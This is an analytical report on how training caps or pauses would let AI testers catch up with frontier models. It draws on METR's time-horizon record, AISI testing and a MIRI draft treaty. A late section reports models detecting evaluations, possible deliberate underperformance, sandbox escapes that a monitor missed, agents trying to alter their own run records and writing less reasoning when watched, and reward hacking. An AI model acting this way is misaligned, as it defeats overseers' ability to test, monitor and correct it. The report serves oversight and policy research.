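# How a compute cap or a training pause would change an AI inspectorate's capability lag

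## What an inspectorate's capability lag is and what a limit on training would limit

An AI inspectorate is a body with the right, under an agreement, to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help a novice build a biological weapon. An international inspectorate would operate under an agreement between states. Its inspectors would test frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not developers have released them. No international inspectorate exists.

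While an inspectorate's staff write tests for one generation of models, developers train the next. Capability lag is how far the tests trail the frontier. Several proposals for slowing AI development would limit the training of frontier models, by a legal cap on computation or by a pause. Such a limit might let the testers catch up, depending on how much of the frontier's progress comes from the activity it restricts. Developers also improve models through better methods, further training after the main run, and more computation when the model answers.

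Inspectors first need access to the model, preferably before release and in a version without the refusals that developers train into their public products. They then try to draw out its best performance with prompts, tools, extra training or larger budgets, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking exercise with a bare prompt may pass it with better tools and a hundred attempts, so inspectors who stop at the bare prompt can underrate it. They also need tasks hard enough that the model fails some of them. If it passes every one, they learn only a minimum for its ability.

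Many treaty proposals would have inspectors check computation rather than test models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements that would control AI through its chips. Seven would put inspectors on site at data centres, six would allow challenge inspections (visits on demand to a suspect site), and three would have a declared computation run again to check the developer's account of it. These measures establish what the chips did but not what the resulting model can do, so the proposals rely on a compute threshold, a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this approach weakens over time because dangerous capabilities come to require less computation, until facilities small enough to hide from inspectors are sufficient. Testing capabilities directly avoids that weakness,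 provided the testers can keep up.

### The testers that exist and the state of the politics

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, comes closest to an inspectorate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI's access resumed after 17 days.

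The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Private testers include Apollo Research, a British firm, and METR, an American non-profit. Because they are private, they need developers' consent for any access beyond what the public gets.

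Political interest in a limit grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. They argued that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The tools would provide "the option to buy time", in the signatories' words, quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

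On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, which is essentially an inspectorate's task. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, and has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

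No agreement is in force. The American and Chinese presidents ended their September summit without a formal deal on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Chatham House argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the British effort needs both countries to take part.

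### Three measures of lag

Training compute provides a way to measure capability lag. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. A run's effective compute is its compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. Because these gains multiply, it is convenient to count them in powers of ten, so that they add. A tenfold gain counts as 1, a fivefold gain as 0.7 and a threefold gain as about 0.5.

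*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and separates several senses in which one side can trail the other. Three of them also apply to an inspectorate that trails the models it tests.

The capability gap is how far the strongest model is above the highest capability level the inspectorate can measure reliably. A gap of 0.6 powers of ten means the strongest model has about four times the effective compute of the strongest model the inspectorate can measure reliably.

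Calendar lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the level the inspectorate can measure now. People often quote lag in months because doing so requires no unit of capability. *Data Insights*, published by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives an example from October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was then the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, and it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. An inspectorate whose tests could measure GLM-5.3 but nothing stronger would have had a calendar lag of six to seven months.

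Catch-up time is the number of months the inspectorate would need, at its own speed, to be able to measure the strongest model. The inspectorate can catch up only if the gap is closing. Unlike the capability gap, which describes the present, and calendar lag, which refers to the past, catch-up time is a forecast, so it depends on how fast both sides move from now on.

### How fast the gap moves

Let G be the capability gap, v the speed of the frontier and r the speed of the testers, with both speeds in powers of ten of effective compute per year. The testers' speed is the rate at which the hardest level they can measure rises, as they write harder tasks and get better at elicitation. If the gap starts at G₀ and the speeds hold steady, then after t years

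G(t) = G₀ + (v − r) × t.

The gap closes only if r exceeds v, and closing it takes G₀/(r − v) years.

An example shows what a limit does to this sum. Frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, which adds 0.7 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate on 5 November. For algorithmic progress, the example uses 3× a year, which adds 0.5. That is the historical average Ho and colleagues found in 2024 for pre-training, the first large training of a model on text, as summarised in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Compute and algorithmic progress together give v = 1.2. The testers' speed, r = 1.0, and the starting gap, G₀ = 0.6, are assumptions not based on any measurement.

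With no limit, the gap widens by 0.2 a year and reaches 0.8 after twelve months. A cap that stops training runs from growing removes the 0.7 from v and leaves 0.5, so the testers gain 0.5 a year and close the gap in about 14 months. A full stop sets v to zero, and the testers close the gap in about seven months. Six months after each policy begins, the three measures are as follows.

| Policy | Frontier speed (v) | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time from then |
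|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.2 | 0.70 | 7.0 months | none, the gap is widening |
| Cap on the size of training runs | 0.5 | 0.35 | 7.0 months | 8.4 months |
| Full stop | 0 | 0.10 | 7.0 months | 1.2 months |

Calendar lag began at six months and has risen to seven in every row, including the one where the testers have almost drawn level. The reason lies in how it counts. Suppose a pause has lasted t years. The testers can now measure a level G₀ − rt below the frozen frontier. The frontier passed that level (G₀ − rt)/v years before the pause began, with v the speed before the pause. Adding the t years of the pause itself gives

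calendar lag = t + (G₀ − rt)/v = G₀/v + (1 − r/v) × t.

Calendar lag changes by 1 − r/v months with each month of the pause. With r at 1.0 and v at 1.2, it rises by a sixth of a month each month. It reaches 7.2 months as the testers arrive at the frontier, then drops immediately to zero because the frontier is still at the level they have reached. Until then, the testers are covering levels that the frontier passed before the limit took effect, so their calendar lag is the same with or without the limit. A government that judged a pause by calendar lag would conclude after six months that it was failing, although in this example the testers would have closed five-sixths of the gap.

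The length of the catch-up depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, gives a best guess for early 2026 of around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. At 10×, algorithmic progress moves the frontier forward by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, which is the testers' assumed speed, so a cap on run size only holds the gap constant. At 2×, the cap closes the gap in about ten months. At 50×, the gap widens by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year despite the cap. The 14-month result therefore depends on the older, slower estimate of algorithmic progress.

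The testers' speed matters as much. If r were 0.5 instead of 1.0, a cap on run size would only hold the gap constant with algorithmic progress at 3×, and a full stop would take 14 months instead of seven to close it. A cap turns a widening gap into a closing one only when r lies between the speed of algorithmic progress and the total speed of the frontier, here between 0.5 and 1.2. Above that range, testers would catch up without any limit, and below it they would need a full stop. Interruptions in testing also widen the gap. If AISI's testing had stood still during the 17 days without new models, a frontier moving at 1.2 a year would have gained almost 0.06, about a tenth of the assumed gap.

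The frontier may also slow without any law. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4× a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and v would fall from 1.2 to about 1.05. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

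### What a limit on training would reach

The example includes two sources of capability, training compute and algorithmic progress. Models also improve through post-training and inference scaling, and a legal limit restricts each of the four to a different degree.

Training compute is the easiest to police, because it needs large, conspicuous facilities. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known one has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Developers can increase training compute by using more chips at once, training for longer or buying better chips, and a limit on total FLOP covers all three.

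Algorithmic progress needs no such facility once someone has found the better method. Ho suspects that much of this progress comes from better data, such as cleaner text and training material written by other models, rather than from new algorithms. Some may also come from scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. A cap on run size would hold back these improvements as well as training compute, so the gain from a cap could be larger than the example implies.

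Post-training, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, is training applied to a model after its first large training on text. It can substitute for a bigger first stage. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A cap on training runs covers post-training only if the law counts both stages toward the same total.

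Inference scaling gets more capability from a finished model by using more computation on each task, either by letting the model reason for longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. It involves no training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, combine inference scaling with post-training. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

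The example leaves out these last two sources because the 3× estimate covers only pre-training. Suppose, for illustration, that they add 0.4 a year under either kind of limit. If new training stopped, the frontier would still move at 0.4 a year, and the testers would need a year to catch up instead of seven months. Under a cap on run size, the frontier would move at 0.9 a year, so the testers would gain only 0.1 a year and need six years to catch up.

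Legal limits differ in what they attach to. A compute cap can apply to a single training run, as the thresholds in many treaty proposals do, or to a developer's research as a whole. A training pause halts the training of more capable models while existing ones may stay in use. Other limits attach to what a model can do, or to the danger it poses. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, put forward options of each kind except the cap on single runs:

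- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, which would leave 5% for everything else.
- A rule on which models may help to automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
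- A ceiling on risk, for example less than 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors as the judges.

| Limit | Training compute | Algorithmic progress | Post-training | Inference scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a single training run | stops its growth at the cap | continues, except for gains that need larger runs | reached only if the cap counts it | untouched |
| Cap on research compute | squeezed, since runs draw on the same budget | slowed, with fewer experiments | slowed | untouched |
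| Training pause | stopped | research may continue, but no new model can use it | stopped if the pause covers it | continues on existing models |
| Limit tied to capability or risk | covered | covered | covered | covered if testers allow for larger budgets |

None of the limits on computation in the table restricts inference scaling. A minimum share for customers even directs chips towards it, because serving customers is inference. A pause also creates an overhang, which is capability that developers could gain quickly once the pause ends. It builds up because researchers can keep finding better methods that they are not yet allowed to use, and chips accumulate.

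A limit tied to capability covers all four sources of capability gains, because a gain from any of them raises a model's score. But the assessors could not enforce a limit set above the highest level they can measure, because a model just past that level and a model far past it would both pass every task.

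## METR's task tests: testers falling behind with no limit on training

The testers' speed, r, can be estimated from METR's record rather than assumed. METR has measured successive frontier models on one scale since March 2025, and it has enlarged its task set twice because the models were outgrowing it. No law limited training in that period, so the record is a baseline for testers when training is unrestricted.

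### How METR measures a model

METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to score models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone.

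METR gets most of its data on how long tasks take humans by paying contractors to attempt them as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The tasks come from the same three fields, and a program can score each answer.

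To test a new model, METR's staff first combine it with a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, then run the model six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check that the model had a large enough budget and look for reward hacking, where a model earns the score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The runs take a day in theory, but the process takes at least one to two weeks in practice because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

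METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. In a simple form,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the fraction t/H is 1, so p is one half. To locate H, the testers need tasks on both sides of it. When a model passes nearly everything, a curve that crosses one half at 15 hours may fit about as well as one that crosses at 60, and the estimate loses its upper limit. An inspectorate needs the upper limit most, because it has to establish what a model cannot do.

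Even a precisely measured horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An inspectorate could not infer from a two-hour horizon that one particular three-hour task, such as a step in a cyberattack, was beyond the model.

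### Three task suites in twenty months

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that people needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks that drove the results. Only 14 tasks took eight hours or more. The suite still had tasks well beyond Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. By the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and the upper end of METR's confidence interval for it was 4.4 times the estimate.

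In January 2026 METR released a suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks to the first suite, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The upper end had fallen to 2.3 times the estimate. All 73 added tasks came from METR's existing collection and had passed its quality checks since the first suite, so ten months' work had gone mainly into finishing existing tasks.

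The improvement lasted a few weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who had recently joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, a wider margin than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which another METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity, estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but a dozen or so of the tasks.

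On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The notice does not give Mythos a score. On the same page METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, citing limited capacity as the reason for such gaps.

METR enlarged its task suite for the second time on 20 November. It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human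 Work*, cites The Information's report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### The testers' speed

The three suites allow a rough comparison of the hardest level METR could measure with the strongest model it had measured. In the table, the ceiling of the first suite is eight hours, a guess based on the length of its tasks, and a working week is 40 hours.

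| Date | METR's ceiling | Strongest measured model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 8 hours | about 1 hour |
| January 2026 | 16 hours | 5.3 hours |
| November 2026 | at least 40 hours | about 40 hours |

In the first ten months the ceiling doubled once while the frontier doubled 2.4 times. Over the whole twenty months the ceiling doubled at least 2.3 times and the frontier 5.3 times. The ceiling therefore rose at a little under half the frontier's pace, or somewhat faster if the new suite measures well beyond a working week. On this scale, the testers could have measured a model eight times as strong as the best one available in March 2025, but only three times as strong in January 2026.

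If the horizon rises in step with effective compute, and the frontier moves at 1.2 powers of ten a year, METR's record implies that r is about 0.5. That is half the speed in the worked example, and it matches the slower case in which a cap on the size of training runs only holds the gap constant. A state-funded inspectorate might be faster than METR, a small non-profit, and it would have to be for a cap to help it gain on the frontier.

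By 19 November, the eve of the second enlargement, the capability gap was from 16 hours to about 40 hours. That is 1.3 doublings, or roughly 0.5 powers of ten of effective compute. The calendar lag was at least six months, since the frontier had reached the ceiling by 8 May. The testers had no catch-up time because they were progressing more slowly than the frontier. The gap and the calendar lag are close to those in the worked example, which starts with a gap of 0.6 powers of ten and a lag of six months.

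The update of 20 November narrowed the gap in one step, and may have closed it for public models on tasks with checkable answers. To match the frontier's growth since January, the new ceiling would have to be about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Even a ceiling that high would be enough only until about April 2027 at the current rate. The update would also still not cover a stronger model that a developer has not released.

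Several researchers have asked how reliable the underlying scale is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and was close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. The doublings in the table all lie above the flat stretch, so they are fairly comparable. The earlier rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to an hour falls mostly within it, so that rise reflects less progress than it appears to.

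*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. The frontier's speed is therefore better established than the size of the gap on any given day. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better contractors. If METR did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

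Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that METR's chart tracks useful work at all. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own staff's work, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with less context to absorb and clearer criteria for success. If the gap between tests and practice is this large, the frontier is moving more slowly in the ways that matter to an employer, and testers are less far behind. This should reassure an inspectorate only a little, because breaking into a network is close to METR's kind of task, with a result that a program can check.

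### What slows the testers down

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human timings for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. A group of governments could easily afford that, though it is a lot of money for a non-profit. Twenty contractors could complete the timings in about a month.

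But the cost rises as the frontier advances. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so the same hundred timings would cost ten times as much a year later if the tasks lengthened to match. Money could still cover that, but time is a harder constraint, because timing a person on a task takes as long as the person needs to do it. Once the frontier's horizon reaches about 620 working hours, which is about 14 months away on the current trend, a single timing will take as long as the horizon takes to double again. Several people could share some of the long tasks, although METR prefers tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, because a set of short problems is no harder than one of them.

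METR has already had to estimate how long people take on most of its longest tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had measured human times, compared with six of 14 in the first suite. The ratings are therefore weakest at the lengths where the strongest models differ.

Testing each new release takes time away from building harder tasks. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, a period of about 13 weeks, METR added eight models to its chart. At one to two weeks each, testing them one at a time would take eight to 16 weeks. The staff could overlap some of this work, but the same small organisation also had a new suite to build. Cotra expected trouble by March, writing that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create tasks able to measure the true horizons through the end of the year.

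Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to elicit its full ability, and adding more tasks doesn't fix this. In January METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from AISI, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. The difference in scores was statistically significant for both models, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold drew out slightly better performance. Testing GPT-4o only on Inspect would have underestimated its horizon by about a third. Large run-time budgets also make testing more expensive, because testers must pay for as much computation as a determined user would buy.

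Testers depend on developers for access. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" before the release of GPT-5, a set of questions designed to show whether the test results could mislead, and the answers raised METR's confidence in the results. The public may see less than the testers do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An inspectorate backed by a treaty could demand access, but it would still have to agree with developers on what it may publish, and other governments might not accept a conclusion if they cannot read the evidence for it.

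When tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, developers fall back on opinion. Anthropic's evaluations could rule out ASL-4 capabilities, a danger level in its safety policy, for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 achieved the top scores on those tests. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's survey of its own employees, and an inspectorate could hardly accept one as proof.

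### Tests written by AI

If stronger models made testers faster, r would rise along with v in the sum of speeds, and the gap might stop growing without any limit on training. METR tried a direct version of this in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

The result fits a wider pattern in the update. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, while continuing to improve on tasks with checkable answers. Developers have driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and clear signal of success. A good evaluation gives no such signal, because its author may learn only months later, after several models have attempted it, whether it measured the intended skill or had a loophole.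 So this training does comparatively little to improve models at the work testers need help with.

Models speed up other parts of testing. METR uses them to flag runs that may contain reward hacking, and people then review those runs. In the GPT-5 evaluation, an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. This shortens the weeks-long gap between receiving a model and publishing its score, but it does not raise the highest level of ability the tests can measure.

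One experiment is weak evidence that models will remain unable to design useful test tasks. METR's staff judged the designs by whether they were useful to METR, which is a high standard, and the experiment did not test whether a model can help a human author write tasks faster. The next generation of models may do better, but a training pause would also hold the testers' AI assistants at the level where their designs were of no use.

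### What a freeze would ease and what it would not

A freeze would ease most of the testers' time constraints. The tasks they must write and time would stop getting longer. With no new releases waiting to be tested, the staff who now test each model could build tasks instead. Slower methods would also become practical. A study of whether AI helps novices develop biological weapons took months, too long to inform a decision about a model that its developer will soon replace. During a freeze, such a study would still cover the strongest model when it finished.

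Longer tasks do not help if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. AISI found signs of this in its pre-release testing, published on 2 December as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The 96% does not prove that Mythos held anything back, or that it can tell a test from ordinary use, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would produce the same figure. But an inspector who sees a low score from such a model has to rule out deliberate underperformance before relying on it.

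METR ruled it out for GPT-5 largely by having an AI read the model's reasoning. That check depends on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many of the properties behind it are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网 gives the main numbers:

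- **Reasoning that leaves no trace.** Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI had tested managed problems of about six minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models are better at leaving out content when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figure for how often it happens in normal use.
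- **Escapes that a monitor misses.** AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models.

The sandbox figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all runs. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure overstates what an ordinary user would get. The newest model AISI has tested, codenamed DERWENT, reached 32% on the same measure. AISI has not disclosed who developed it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard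 to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Developers also report that their newer models are harder to monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI also found that its agents write much less reasoning once they learn a monitor is watching. Some agents had tried to alter their own run records, but their reasoning stayed legible in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any had managed to alter it.

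A freeze would leave all of this unchanged, because models that recognise tests and reason without writing already exist, but it could prevent further decline. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that better pre-training and some architecture changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its control over what it writes. A full stop to training would halt both kinds of change. A cap on the size of training runs would slow the gains from pre-training, but if it did not count post-training, developers could keep adding reinforcement learning, and their models could get better at controlling the text that inspectors read. The testers' speed of about 0.5 a year measures how fast they build harder tasks. METR's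 record contains no comparable rate for finding ways to test a model that recognises the test.

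## A treaty cap of 10^24 operations per training run

METR's record comes from a period when developers could train models of any size. The most detailed plan for ending that freedom is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they want governments to be able to hold it off for decades if necessary. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list the draft, now called "Plan S", among the lasting regimes that governments could set up during a shorter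 slowdown.

### The limits and the reasons for them

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Any run between 10^22 FLOP and its ban | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | allowed without a report |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | banned |

Any process that changes a model's parameters counts as training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before a run in the monitored band, the host country must give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It can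 also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24.

The 10^24 limit is slightly below the size of near-frontier runs in August 2025, for which MIRI's example was DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI expects models below the limit to be safe with the methods of that time, and wants a buffer against better methods. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases the choice on the fact that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to reach dangerous capabilities.

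The 10^23 limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running downloaded models, but they can stop people from modifying them heavily, because that takes a lot of computation.

The 10^22 line keeps small users out of the system. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to do that much training, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the line by accident. Models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. The draft requires any group of chips larger than sixteen H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, and sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24.

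Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they want to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance, and inspectors can check the figure.

### Which part of the target stands still

In the worked example, the cap held training runs at their present size, so every better method still moved the frontier. A cap of 10^24 operations is far below the size of the largest runs, so new models would start out weaker than existing ones, which would remain the frontier for some years.

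Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so suppose the largest to date used 10^27 FLOP. A new model trained at the cap would use a thousandth of that. To match the older model, training methods would have to become 1,000 times more efficient, which would take about six years at 3× a year, or three years at 10×. Until then, the pretraining of existing models stays fixed, but developers can still improve those models with post-training up to the cap, better tools and prompts, and larger compute budgets at run time, since the draft treaty does not restrict inference.

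How soon the testers catch up depends on how much these improvements add. If existing models did not improve at all, testers working at METR's speed would catch up in 14 months, the same as under a complete halt. If post-training and inference scaling added the 0.4 a year assumed in the worked example, the testers would need six years. By then new models might have overtaken the existing ones, and the frontier would be moving again.

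For the first few years, then, the 10^23 limit on post-training matters more to the testers than the 10^24 limit on new models. The post-training limit looks tight. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. The draft would allow 0.01% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, although existing models have already had part of that gain.

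The draft applies the limit to each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Developers need not report runs below 10^22 operations. A developer could therefore improve an old model in many small steps without telling anyone, unless the parties closed the gap. Inspectors would have to allow for this by doing their own post-training before they test. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^23 FLOP would take a thousand H100s about 28 hours, which is well within an inspectorate's means.

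### What the technical body would test

Article XIII lets the technical body require evaluations of models from declared training or post-training. The body's staff would run the evaluations in their own facilities or in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest testing for dangerous abilities in particular fields and for unexpected behaviour, and checking the training data for signs that a developer is teaching the model to automate AI research. They also want the staff to keep up with new elicitation methods.

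Read literally, the article does not cover the models that would matter most in the early years. A frontier model that predates the treaty did not come from declared training, so the technical body could demand a test only after the developer had declared further training on it. Inspectors could buy access to a released model like any customer, but the article would give them no right to an unreleased model or to a version that does not refuse requests. To catch up with the frozen frontier, the inspectorate would need the article to cover existing models too, and even then it could not test models it did not know about.

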